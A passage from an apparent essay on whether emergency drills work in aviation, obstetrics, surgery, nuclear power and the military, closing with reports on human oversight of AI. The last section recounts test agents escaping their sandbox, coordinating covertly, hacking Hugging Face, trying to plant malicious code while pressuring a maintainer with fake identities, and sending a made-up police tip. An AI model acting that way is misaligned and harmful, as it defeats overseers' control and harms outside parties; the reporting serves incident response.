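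Gillen scored the crews from 1 to 5, with 3 meeting the FAA's standard for an airline pilot. At high altitude, trained crews averaged 3.72 and untrained crews 2.67. At low altitude, the averages were 3.70 and 2.60. Both differences are about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for one hour of training. But all the crews recovered, so the experiment shows that trained crews handled the aircraft better without showing whether training prevents crashes.

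It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the routine itself. The trained crews had an extra hour in the simulator and practised one problem at high altitude and one at low altitude. Their briefing covered managing time when low on fuel, which the Newark test required. The practice exercises differed from the tests, but another hour of relevant practice without the callouts might have helped nearly as much. Gillen also notes that the crews were volunteers who had just finished their regular training, so they may have been sharper than usual.

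### Better decisions, slower hands

A later experiment separated the routine from the practice. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, had 24 airline pilots fly the same five training scenarios, but taught only 12 of them a routine called COOL:

1. Calm down. Take a deep breath, sit upright, and relax the shoulders and hands.
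2. Observe. Read out the basic instruments and describe what the aircraft is doing, before trying to explain it.
3. Outline. Consider what makes sense and what doesn't, then form a diagnosis.
4. Lead. Make a plan and carry it out.

Pilots were told to deal with any immediate danger before starting the routine. All 24 then flew four flights alone in a simulated Seneca. On one, a wing flap stuck as they extended the flaps to land. On another, cargo slid towards the tail and forced the nose up. The other two involved a false stall warning after a bird strike and an airspeed display that became steadily less accurate.

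The researchers judged each pilot against a list of good responses. The table shows the average share of these that the pilots achieved.

| Kind of response | Taught the routine | Not taught the routine |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling the aircraft at once | 55% | 78% |
| Identifying the problem | 50% | 50% |
| Making safe decisions afterwards | 60% | 34% |

Pilots who used the routine made better decisions, such as choosing a longer final approach when they couldn't trust the airspeed. But they controlled the aircraft less well in the first moments. When the flap stuck, all 12 pilots without the routine kept the aircraft from tilting more than 40 degrees, but only eight of the 12 with it did.

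The cargo problem shows one way this can happen. Among the pilots with usable recordings, eight knew the routine and let the nose rise too far. Five of them began reading out their instruments before they recovered. One took a deep breath and reported that the nose was more than 30 degrees up and still rising, with a stall warning sounding, before trying to recover. The instruction to fly first was evidently not enough to stop pilots from starting the routine too soon.

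Premature callouts don't explain every slow response. Four pilots with the routine let the aircraft tilt too far. The researchers had recordings of two of them, and neither had started calling out readings early. Keeping an extra procedure in mind may have distracted the pilots, but so may knowing that the researchers wanted to see it used. *Startle and Surprise Intervention Training*, a thesis that probably describes the same project, found no significant difference in how pilots responded to the first disturbance. If it is the same project, the routine's measured harm depends partly on how researchers score that response.

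The routine also didn't improve diagnosis, although two of its steps were meant to. Its benefit may have come from encouraging pilots to act cautiously when they weren't sure what was wrong. None of the 24 pilots identified the sliding cargo, but several still chose to fly higher or prepare for landing earlier, which was safer whatever the cause.

Most of the pilots found the routine useful, but some thought it was too long to carry out while they were startled. Landman and colleagues suggest adding "fly" as the first step and having pilots practise when to begin the routine. In an airliner, one pilot could read out the instruments while the other kept flying. A single overseer can't split the work this way, so a routine is safer where the system will stay stable for a minute than where the overseer must act within seconds.

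Pilots' approval of a routine is a poor substitute for this kind of test. According to Landman and colleagues, participants in *Startle Effect Management* (Field, Boland and colleagues, 2018) rated a similar routine 8.3 out of 10. But their task was to carry out the routine correctly, not to make the best decisions, so the rating can't show whether the routine would help them in an emergency.

### What pilots say they do

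*Unraveling the Unexpected* (2026) aimed to identify which events pilots find most unexpected, how they manage them and how airlines could train them better. In *Air Carrier Training Recommendations to Address Limitations of Pilot Procedures* (2022), Cruit, Kochan and colleagues asked 50 US airline pilots similar questions in interviews of about an hour.

The events that surprised these pilots most were failures of aircraft systems, such as an engine or the landing gear. Environmental hazards like ice and wake turbulence came next, followed by the behaviour of crew members or passengers. So the surprises were often familiar kinds of event that happened at an unexpected time or in an unexpected way, and predictable drills leave out that unexpectedness.

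Pilots said they put flying the aircraft first, followed checklists and got help from colleagues, including people on the ground. They also spoke of "winding the clock", meaning taking time to think before acting. When no procedure fitted, they adapted one they knew or used their understanding of the aircraft. One pilot recognised that smoke was coming from an electrical fire because they had dealt with one before.

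Past experience helps only if the new problem really resembles the old one. Varied practice could give pilots more cases to compare, including some that look alike but need different responses.

Most of the pilots thought that they and their colleagues handled unexpected events well, though some better than others. Cruit and colleagues point out that their study did not measure performance, and the simulator experiments give good reason to doubt such self-assessments. Despite their confidence, the pilots wanted more simulator training with unexpected events.

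Observing crews at work can show more than asking them questions. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, analysed how crews divided their attention between levels of control, from handling the aircraft moment by moment to setting goals for the flight. Crews who performed well moved between these levels often and regularly. This fits the mixed results of the COOL routine, which improved planning but weakened immediate control. A good routine would have to bring the pilot's attention back to the aircraft between steps.

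### How the rules changed

Regulators have responded partly by requiring pilots to practise situations they used to avoid. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to recover from full stalls and upsets, a change that FAA training slides link to the 2009 crash of Colgan Air flight 3407 and the law that followed. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, considers an aircraft to be in an upset if its nose is more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, if it is tilted more than 45 degrees, or if its speed is wrong for the conditions.

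Older stall exercises could make recovery look too easy. John Frearson, who leads the Australian regulator's flight simulation team, described one in Flight Safety Australia's *legends of the stall* (2021). Instructors had shown him that a Boeing 777 at 15,000 feet had enough power to fly out of a stall if the pilot simply opened the throttles. He said the loss of flight 447 showed how ineffectual such training was, because it didn't reflect what really happens.

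Adding full stalls makes practice more realistic, but the stalls won't surprise pilots who know when they are coming. European and US authorities have therefore also called for training that deals with startle and surprise. This is harder to write into a rule, because pilots soon learn to expect any scenario they must all complete.

Evidence-based training goes further by using data from accidents, incidents and normal flights to decide which threats matter, instead of having pilots repeat a fixed list of manoeuvres, as in the older approach. Airlines also assess broader skills, such as decision making, across different scenarios. ICAO's manual, which van Oorschot quotes, advises airlines to vary the type and timing of events so that pilots don't become too familiar with them.

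Such a programme still has to fit into the few days a year that pilots spend in simulators. Van Oorschot writes that airlines often use this time to practise the skills that regulators require them to test. But unpredictable training need not take longer, since both groups in the Delft experiment flew for about the same time.

### When people train for the test

Predictable tests give airlines a reason to train narrowly. If the examiner will ask for the same engine failure every six months, an airline can raise its pass rate most easily by having pilots practise that failure. The pass rate then measures how well pilots prepared for the test and is weak evidence of how they would handle anything else.

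Some people in the industry have complained about this. In NASA's *Training for Emergencies*, one contributor wrote of their airline, "We certify our pilots, not train them". The airline often trained two captains together during a proficiency check and had to rush through many events. The contributor thought that crews had learned to rush on real flights too, and made bad decisions as a result. In another discussion of emergency training for NASA, a speaker described most of the exercises they saw as "see the light and do the procedure". These individual accounts can't show how common the problem is, but they describe the kind of training that left the pilots in Casner's experiment unprepared.

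At worst, people stop preparing even for the test. In January 2014, the US Air Force disclosed that nuclear missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had shared answers to a monthly exam on their duties. Investigators eventually implicated about 90 officers, roughly half the base's launch officers. The pass mark was 90%, but commanders used the scores to help decide promotions, so many officers believed they needed 100%. When the Air Force retested its missile crews, more than nine in ten passed.

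Most of these officers therefore seem to have known the material, but commanders could no longer tell from a perfect score who knew the procedures and who had copied the answers.

Unannounced and varied tests are harder to game, but an examiner can't fairly compare the scores of a pilot who faced a simple engine failure and one who faced a confusing instrument fault. An airline could keep a fixed test for basic handling, where everyone should meet the same standard, and use unfamiliar scenarios to find out what each crew needs to practise. If the results of those scenarios didn't count towards promotion, pilots would have less reason to look for the answers in advance.

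## Whether rehearsal improves real outcomes

A pilot who lands safely in a simulator after varied practice has shown that the practice worked in the simulator. Airlines, hospitals and navies want to know whether practice reduces deaths in real emergencies, which is much harder to find out.

Because emergencies are rare, chance has a large effect on yearly injury counts. Suppose that one kind of emergency injures an average of two patients a year at a hospital, and that training cuts the average to one. Without the training, the hospital would still have a 14% chance of a year with no injuries. With it, there would still be a 26% chance of two or more. One year's figures could easily make useful training look useless, or the reverse.

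Organisations also seldom introduce training on its own. A hospital that starts holding drills may buy equipment, rewrite its procedures and watch the problem more closely, and any of these could reduce injuries. Organisations also often start training after an unusually bad period. *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* (Saylor, Dria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Texas hospital that began training in 2024 because birth injuries had risen the year before. Injuries from one type of difficult birth then fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of deliveries. The fall could be due to chance, and a hospital should expect some improvement after an unusually bad year even without training.

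### Shoulder dystocia in Bristol

Medicine has the best data, because an emergency that each doctor or midwife rarely sees can still happen often enough in a large hospital for researchers to count. In shoulder dystocia, for example, the baby's head emerges but a shoulder catches behind the mother's pubic bone. The baby may run short of oxygen within minutes. Pulling hard on the head can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that run from the neck to the arm, and leave the arm weak or paralysed. Staff should instead press the mother's thighs back against her abdomen (McRoberts' position), push on the shoulder from outside, turn the baby from inside, or deliver the rear arm first.

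In 2000 Southmead Hospital in Bristol, England, began a one-day course on emergencies in labour for all its maternity staff, with 30 minutes of hands-on practice at freeing a baby's stuck shoulders (shoulder dystocia). *Improving neonatal outcome through practical shoulder dystocia training* (Draycott, Crofts and colleagues, 2008) compared the hospital's records of such cases from the four years before the course with those from 2001 to 2004. Before the training, staff used no recognised manoeuvre in about half of the cases. Their use of McRoberts' position rose from 29% of cases to 87% after the training, and recorded excessive pulling fell from 17% to 9%. Injuries of all kinds fell from 9.3% of cases to 2.3%.

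*Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (2016) followed the same hospital until 2012. The table combines its results with the number of births in each period.

| | 1996–1999 | 2001–2004 | 2009–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of shoulder dystocia | 324 | 262 | 562 |
| Cases in which staff used a recognised manoeuvre | 46% | 92% | 99.8% |
| Brachial plexus injuries | 24 | 6 | 7 |
| Injuries as a share of cases | 7.4% | 2.3% | 1.3% |
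| Injuries per 1,000 births | 1.51 | 0.46 | 0.41 |

None of the 562 babies in the last period had a nerve injury that lasted more than a year.

The last two rows of the table differ because staff who have learned to recognise shoulder dystocia also record more of the mild cases. Recorded cases rose from 2.0% of births in the early 2000s to 3.3% a decade later. Extra mild cases lower the injury rate per case even if no injuries are prevented. Between the second and third periods, injuries per case fell by nearly half, but injuries per birth hardly changed. Both measures fell sharply just after the training began, so better record-keeping can't explain that earlier drop.

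A rise in caesareans might explain part of the improvement. 2 Minute Medicine's *Improved shoulder dystocia management and outcomes after training* notes that the hospital performed more of them after the training began, which may have removed some of the most difficult births from the figures. But this wouldn't explain why staff started using the manoeuvres they had practised, and that change makes it much more plausible that the training helped.

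The course, now called PROMPT, also covers other emergencies, including births where the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby, which can cut off its oxygen. In *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025) report that the average time from diagnosis to delivery in these births fell from 25 minutes before the training to 14 after it. The study had only 34 cases before the training and 28 after, enough to show that staff had become faster but not that the babies did better. The share of babies in poor condition five minutes after birth fell from about 6% to zero, which could easily be chance.

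### Hospitals with other results

Some other hospitals have reported similar success. *Effects of shoulder dystocia training on the incidence of brachial plexus injury* (2011) reports that nerve injuries at a New York hospital fell from 0.40% to 0.14% of vaginal births after training. The mothers who gave birth after the training also weighed less for their height and had smaller babies, which should have made the births easier. But when the researchers adjusted for other factors, only training was still associated with the fall.

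In Helsinki, staff practised in weekly three-hour sessions. MDedge (2022) reports that permanent nerve injuries fell from 43.5% of shoulder dystocia cases to 6.0%, a drop of 86%. That figure overstates the benefit, because staff were recording three times as many cases by then. As a share of all births, permanent injuries fell from 0.05% to 0.02%, which is still a large drop of 60%.

The training made no visible difference at an Irish hospital. MDedge reports 1.5 nerve injuries per 1,000 deliveries in the five years before the training and 1.7 in a five-year period afterwards. Bristol had started from the same rate, and the Irish records covered more than 77,000 deliveries, so a fall like Bristol's would have been obvious.

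Using the right manoeuvre does not guarantee a better result either. *Management of shoulder dystocia* (2007) examined 15 years of records from a unit where use of McRoberts' position rose from 3% to 91% of cases. Nerve injuries became more common over the same years, as did cases in which the baby was short of oxygen. The reason is unclear. In Bristol, though, staff had also learned to pull less hard and to try other manoeuvres, and those changes may have mattered as much as McRoberts' position.

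Small hospitals can rarely tell from their own records whether training improved outcomes. In Hannover, Germany, *Impact of Introducing PROMPT on Permanent Brachial Plexus Injury* found nerve injuries in seven of 48 cases before training and one of 23 afterwards. Only one injury was permanent, and it occurred before the training. Cases of oxygen shortage rose from three to four, although there were far fewer births in the second period. All of these differences could be due to chance. Papageorgiou and colleagues, who work at the hospital, nevertheless describe its data as showing "substantially reduced adverse outcomes".

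### The Scottish trial

Researchers then tried PROMPT across Scotland. The trial's protocol, *THISTLE*, explains that the good results so far had come from "enthusiastic early adopter single-centres", and that the course needed a randomised trial elsewhere. Twelve maternity units took part. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of four that started six months apart, so each unit could serve as a comparison until its turn came. Every unit sent a team of four on a two-day course, and the team then returned to train its colleagues.

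The main outcome was the share of full-term babies with an Apgar score below 7 at five minutes after birth. The Apgar score rates a newborn's breathing, heart rate, muscle tone, reflexes and colour on a scale from 0 to 10. Papageorgiou and colleagues report that the share of babies with low scores in Bristol fell from 0.86% to 0.44% after the training began.

In a Scottish trial of 87,204 births, PROMPT "as implemented" had no impact on this share, according to the University of Aberdeen's *THISTLE* page. Low scores were more common after the training (1.59%) than before it (1.32%), and Papageorgiou and colleagues list the trial under "worsened outcomes". That label is misleading because, in a trial of this design, births under trained staff come later than those under untrained staff, so a nationwide rise from any cause would look like harm from the training.

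When the researchers adjusted for time to account for this, the odds of a low score were 21% lower after a unit's scheduled start date, though the true figure could be anywhere from 37% lower to 1% higher. But some units started early or late, and two never started. When the researchers used the actual start dates, the difference disappeared. A real benefit should have been clearer in that analysis, so the apparent improvement in the first one probably had some other cause.

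The course that seemed to work so well in Bristol did little in Scotland, most likely because many Scottish staff never took it. The researchers couldn't measure how many did, but they thought it unlikely that units had reached, within a year, the 90 to 95% coverage seen in hospitals with good results. If the training halved the risk at births where the staff had practised, and those were only a quarter of all births, the overall risk would fall by about 12%. The trial couldn't rule out a reduction that small.

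Training everyone is difficult mainly because it takes staff away from patients. The Bristol programme cost about €149,000 a year, or €23 a birth, and staff time made up 89% of that. A hospital can afford this more easily than a lawsuit over a baby's brain injury, but it still has to find people to cover shifts while staff train.

Some Scottish units also left out the session on monitoring the baby's heartbeat, and several programmes left out shoulder dystocia. A low Apgar score has many causes besides the emergencies that staff had practised, so even a large improvement in handling one of those emergencies might barely have changed the total number of low scores. The Scottish result is therefore good evidence that a national programme can fail to improve newborns' condition overall, but we cannot infer much from it about whether practising for shoulder dystocia prevents nerve injuries.

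Bristol may also have had more room to improve than units that already handled emergencies well, since its staff often used no recognised manoeuvre at all in the late 1990s. The staff who designed the course worked there, so they had good reason to keep it going and fix what didn't work. Chance may also account for some of the improvement in Bristol's figures, since hospitals with striking improvements are more likely to publish their results.

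*Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome* (Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues, 2017) describes a Dutch trial that gives some evidence that the benefit is real but narrow. The researchers randomly divided 24 maternity units into two groups and sent staff from one group to a simulation centre for a day of teamwork training. Over the next year, the overall rate of serious complications was the same in both groups, but the odds of injury from shoulder dystocia were half as high in the trained units. That difference only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers examined several outcomes, so it could be due to chance.

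Invasive treatment for severe bleeding more than doubled in the trained units. Papageorgiou and colleagues explain that the course had encouraged such treatment, so staff may have been acting sooner on the same amount of bleeding. If so, the training succeeded in getting staff to do what they had practised, but nobody showed that the mothers were better off. A later model based on the trial suggested that the course's benefits began to fade after about three months.

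Cochrane's *Simulation-based obstetric team training to improve the overall outcome* reviewed eight randomised trials in 2020. It concluded that the training probably improves how teams perform at real births and probably reduces injuries from shoulder dystocia, but may make little or no difference to low Apgar scores. The conclusion about injuries is based only on the Dutch trial, and several of that trial's researchers co-wrote the review.

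The content of practice may matter more than the amount. Siassakos, Crofts and colleagues report in *The active components of effective training in obstetric emergencies* that aviation-style teamwork courses alone brought no improvement on labour wards. In the programmes associated with better results, staff practised teamwork while handling specific obstetric emergencies.

### Surgical teams and deaths after surgery

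Surgery provides more data, with deaths as the outcome. In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues (2010) compared 74 US Veterans Health Administration hospitals that had taken part in a team training programme with 34 that had not yet started. Deaths within 30 days of an operation fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others.

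Those percentages look less impressive beside the death rates. The trained hospitals began with 17 deaths per 1,000 operations and the others with 15, and both groups ended at 14. The trained hospitals may have started from a worse year and moved back towards the average. Neily and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing hospitals with similar initial death rates and other characteristics, and still found that deaths fell about 50% faster with training. Deaths also fell by a further 0.5 per 1,000 for each additional three months in the programme.

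This is better evidence than a simple before-and-after comparison, but hospitals joined the programme partly according to how ready they were. A well-run hospital might have volunteered early and improved quickly even without the training.

The programme also involved very little rehearsal. Each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day while staff attended lectures, watched videos and worked in groups. Staff then had to use a checklist to guide a briefing before each operation and a debriefing after it, and they received telephone coaching for a year. In some briefings, they discovered that a patient was taking blood thinners or that equipment was missing. If the programme saved lives, it may have done so by changing what teams did every day rather than by preparing them for rare emergencies.

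### Trials and reviews from 2025 and 2026

The most impressive recent result comes from *Outcomes of a Program to Reduce Birth-Related Mortality in Tanzania* (Kamala, Ersdal, Moshiro and colleagues, 2025), which reports on a programme tested at 30 hospitals and clinics, with more than 277,000 babies. Staff regularly practised emergencies on simulators at work. They also got new equipment, help from trained local facilitators, and data on how their own patients were doing.

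Deaths during labour or in the first day of life fell from 15.3 to 12.5 per 1,000 births. Deaths in the first 24 hours fell from 6.4 to 3.9 per 1,000, while stillbirths during labour stayed at about 8.6. The trial's ISRCTN registry entry lists a monitor for the baby's heartbeat during labour among the equipment, which should mainly have prevented stillbirths. Because stillbirths didn't fall, the monitor doesn't seem to explain the improvement. Practice at helping newborns breathe would explain it better, but so would better tools for treating them.

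*New Study* (2025), a press release from the programme's funder, the Global Financing Facility, reports that maternal deaths fell by 75%. The trial was not mainly designed to measure maternal deaths, and the funder called the size of the fall unexpected, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

An earlier project in Tanzania came closer to testing practice alone. *Evaluating the impact of simulation on patient outcomes* (Zanin, Poletto and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital whose staff practised reviving newborns for three to five minutes a week. Deaths in the first day fell from 11.1 to 7.2 per 1,000 births. Only one hospital took part and there was no comparison group, but the sessions were short enough for almost any hospital to copy.

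Zanin and colleagues reviewed 16 studies of simulation training in the care of seriously ill children and newborns, and the results varied widely. A Michigan hospital held mock cardiac arrests at random times for four years and discussed each one immediately afterward. Survival from real cardiac arrests rose to about 50% within the first year. In California, a year of simulation in the wards did not significantly change how many of 2,626 very small newborns survived without chronic lung disease. The disease usually develops over weeks of treatment in such babies, so practice for the first minutes of life may have had little chance of preventing it.

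Other fields of medicine have less evidence. *Effectiveness of non-technical skills training for healthcare professionals in emergency departments* found no study that had directly measured deaths. *The Impact of Multidisciplinary In Situ Simulation-Based Team Training* found no operating-room study that had isolated the effect of simulation from other changes. Medicine's evidence is strongest for known physical procedures that a team must carry out within minutes, and much weaker for emergencies that are hard to diagnose, which are closer to what many overseers of automated systems face.

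### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from the reactor. A control room light showed only that the signal to close the valve had been sent, so the operators thought the valve was shut. They saw pressure falling while the water level in one tank, the pressuriser, kept rising. Their training had taught them to avoid overfilling the system, so they cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted.

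The presidential commission that investigated the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, judged the operators' training greatly deficient for serious accidents. The simulator they had practised on could not show a rising pressuriser level together with falling pressure. Their training about overfilling was correct for normal operation, but following it in this accident was disastrous. Another crew had made the same mistake in 1977, when operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio cut back emergency cooling after a relief valve stuck open. Their reactor was running at low power, and they found the open valve in time.

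After the accident, US plants bought simulators that copied their own control rooms, and federal rules later required operators to take tests on them. The industry founded an institute to inspect plants and set training standards. Plants also rewrote their emergency procedures so that operators could respond to instrument readings without first working out which kind of accident was happening.

Unexpected automatic shutdowns at a typical US reactor fell from about seven a year in 1980 to less than one a year by 2000. But many such shutdowns start with faulty equipment, and plants improved their maintenance, control rooms and management at the same time as their training. No plants went without the training as a comparison group, so nobody can say how much of the improvement came from simulators.

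The record of serious accidents doesn't show whether rehearsal works either. No US power reactor has had a core melt since Three Mile Island in 1979, but a count that starts just after an accident is bound to look good. The safest conclusion is that Three Mile Island exposed a dangerous gap in what operators had practised and that simulators closed it, though nobody knows how many accidents this has prevented.

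### The Navy's fighter school

The US Navy's training of fighter pilots is the usual example of training that changed the outcome of combat. The measure is the kill ratio, the number of enemy aircraft shot down for each aircraft lost in air combat. Accounts put the Navy's ratio over North Vietnam up to the 1968 bombing halt at between two and four to one, depending on the period and the losses they count. Captain Frank Ault investigated the low ratio for the Navy and blamed both unreliable missiles and poor training.

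In March 1969 the US Navy opened its Fighter Weapons School, Topgun, at Miramar in California. Instructors flew small, agile aircraft in the style of North Vietnamese pilots, fought mock battles against the students and reviewed each one with them in detail. Graduates returned to their squadrons to teach the others. When heavy air fighting resumed in 1972, the Navy's ratio rose to about 12 enemy aircraft shot down for each one it lost in air combat.

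The US Air Force fought the same enemy in the same war but had not introduced similar mock combat, and its ratio stayed at about two to one. If North Vietnamese pilots had got worse, both services' ratios should have improved.

But the two services differed in other ways. The Navy had improved its missiles and how crews looked after them, as Ault had also recommended. It usually flew nearer the coast, where ships' radar could warn its pilots of approaching fighters, and it met a different mix of enemy aircraft. The Air Force's results improved late in the summer of 1972, after it began sending crews faster intelligence on where enemy fighters were, so better information alone could evidently improve results.

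The Navy's ratio for 1972 is also based on small numbers, roughly two dozen victories and two losses, so two more losses would have cut it from 12 to six. The mock combat probably helped, because it gave pilots varied practice against an opponent who behaved like the real one. But the ratio can't show how much of the improvement came from the mock combat.

### Airline accidents since upset training

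Airlines have even fewer events to count. Stall and upset training became mandatory in the US in 2019, but US passenger airlines had no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the ten years between the Colgan Air crash and that deadline, so a count of these accidents cannot show that the training reduced them.

Worldwide figures include more accidents, but still too few to show within a few years whether the training works. If airlines had four fatal loss-of-control accidents a year and the training prevented half of them, researchers would need about 12 years of records from before the change and 12 from after it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the training prevented a quarter, they would need about 55 years of records from each period.

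These figures also hold only if nothing else changes, but the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet in 2020, soon after the new rules took effect. Both 737 MAX crashes happened shortly before the US deadline, and Boeing then redesigned the software that had caused them. The redesign would therefore explain part of any fall in accidents after 2019, even if the new training had no effect. For now, the case for upset training depends on simulator experiments and on what went wrong in earlier accidents.

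### When drills do harm

Practice can injure people directly, and any fair estimate of its benefits has to account for those injuries. In 1967 a Delta Air Lines crew practising an approach with two engines at reduced power crashed near New Orleans, killing 19 people, most of them on the ground. Such accidents were one reason airlines moved dangerous exercises into simulators.

Lifeboat drills are harder to move into a simulator, because the crew need to know that their own boat will launch. In 2001 Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed ten years of accidents with lifeboats and their launching gear, and counted 12 deaths and 87 injuries, all in drills or tests. Those deaths made up 16% of all deaths on the merchant ships it covered. Experienced seafarers had been doing or supervising the work. A common danger was a hook that could open too early and drop the boat and its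 crew into the sea.

Lifeboat drills are worth the risk only if the practice saves more lives in real evacuations than are lost in the drills. Regulators have tried to make the drills safer. International rules changed in 2006 so that ships could lower a boat in a drill without its crew on board, which tests the equipment but gives the crew less practice at boarding the boat and going down in it. Later rules made owners check the release hooks and replace unsafe ones, which makes both drills and real evacuations safer without reducing practice.

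Other harm comes from people who mistake an exercise for the real thing. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* recounts how, on 9 November 1979, a recorded missile attack meant for an exercise went out by mistake beyond the headquarters of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air-defence command. American air-defence aircraft took off in response. Checks exposed the false warning in less than six minutes and commanders recalled the aircraft, none of which carried nuclear weapons. The recording was realistic enough to be good for training, so it was also convincing to people who didn't know where it had come from.

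An exercise can also alarm outsiders, even when everyone taking part knows it is an exercise. During Able Archer, a NATO command exercise in 1983, Soviet forces made unusual preparations for war. A later US intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared that the exercise concealed preparations for a real attack, though how widespread that fear was remained uncertain. Organisers can reduce this danger by telling outside observers that an exercise is coming, without telling participants what will go wrong.

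## Rehearsing the oversight of AI systems

Airlines and hospitals have spent decades learning which drills work, but most organisations that use AI have yet to hold a drill for AI incidents. In 2026 ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, surveyed more than 1,800 security professionals. *Adopted, Not Rehearsed* (Hinton, 2026) reports that 8% said their organisation regularly held exercises for AI incidents, while 64% said it had held none. The 71% reported by Infosecurity Magazine covers only the 494 European respondents. Exercises were more common among the 147 respondents in India, where 21% reported regular exercises and 49% reported none, according to The New Indian Express' *Most Indian firms lack AI-specific cyber incident response plans*.

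These figures probably overstate how much organisations rehearse human oversight. The scenarios ISACA lists include criminals using AI for phishing and employees misusing AI tools. Staff can rehearse both without practising how to stop an AI system that is doing something wrong.

In an ISACA poll of more than 3,400 people in fields such as auditing, security and privacy, only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly (ISACA, *The AI Security Gap*). Another 39% did not know whether such a process existed (ISACA, *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*, 2026). When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system in a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% thought they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% thought it would take longer, according to an earlier ISACA release (2026).

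The 56% who didn't know how long a halt would take are weaker evidence than they look, because an auditor who doesn't know may work with an engineer who does. The 32% who believed they could halt a system within an hour may be more worrying. If only 12% had a regularly tested process, at least 20% of all respondents were relying on an estimate that nobody regularly checks.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

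In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. These agents were taking a test of hacking ability, with some safeguards switched off, and searched online for the answers. In August, OpenAI published a technical report describing what its staff knew and did at each stage.

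Staff saw early signs of trouble nearly eight weeks before the shutdown. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed that an agent was using an improvised message board and that some agents had reached the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted responders to suspicious scanning inside the research network. They traced the scanning to the hacking test and found that agents were using a shared software service to exchange messages. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

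On 4 July the agents' activity crashed that service. The next day responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it, so they took it offline and began closing the gaps they had found. The hacking tests resumed on 7 July. The June responders had identified the message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge of detection and response were not yet aware of it.

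The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced a security incident. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

The alert that led to the shutdown concerned unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems and came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. Responders began stopping the test runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face's own findings supported the link. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the family of research models involved. They then found another version from the same family and shut it down on 29 July.

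Noticing the activity was only part of the problem. The June responders noticed it and understood much of it, but decided to let the test continue. What they knew about the message board did not reach the leaders who needed it in July. Responders began stopping the test runs more than five hours after the alert of 19 July, and shut down the last version of the model ten days after the alert.

OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have prompted a faster response. But the June decision was harder than it looks now, because the responders were watching agents behave like hackers during a hacking test and may have seen the scanning as part of the exercise. In Landman's terms, they had a frame that fitted most of what they saw.

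OpenAI has since deployed software that scans its agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI says the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The alert would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the test, and the staff on call in June had advised against stopping it.

OpenAI's account does not show that a lack of drills caused the delay. The company's plan for improving incident response is mainly a set of rules about which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause or end an activity. These rules address gaps in authority and information that practice alone can't fill. But the plan does not mention drills or exercises for the responders, who will first use the new rules in a real incident unless they rehearse them.

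### One hour at the AI Security Institute

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem the same month and contained it faster. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved.

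Agents had been acting outside their task since 25 July, so the problem had gone unnoticed for up to three days. AISI later found such actions in 10 of its 122 runs. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and only general security monitoring raised the alarm. A human maintainer kept the malicious code out of the project by refusing to approve it, even after the agent used fake identities to apply pressure.

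AISI doesn't attribute its speed to rehearsal, and its task was easier than OpenAI's because it had to stop only one evaluation and the agents hadn't broken into its other systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes an investigation by the nonprofit METR, which found that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had used the message board. AISI's staff also had unusually clear evidence, because an attempt to plant malicious code in a stranger's project can't be mistaken for normal test behaviour. AISI's response shows that people can contain an AI incident within an hour under favourable conditions, but we can't tell from comparing the two cases whether practice would have helped OpenAI do the same.

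In some other cases, people took months to notice. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at a security company, between July and October 2026 four AI companies disclosed about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by AI agents. In one, an Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police, and nobody detected it for 72 days.

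### What organisations practise

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company's teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*. That sounds like a tabletop exercise, in which nobody has to notice the incident or operate the controls.

An Axios report, reprinted by Ya Libnan as *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), describes executives at several AI companies preparing for the public and political reaction to a catastrophe, mainly by educating members of Congress. This may help lawmakers respond sensibly, but it won't prepare an engineer to stop a system after an alert in the middle of the night.

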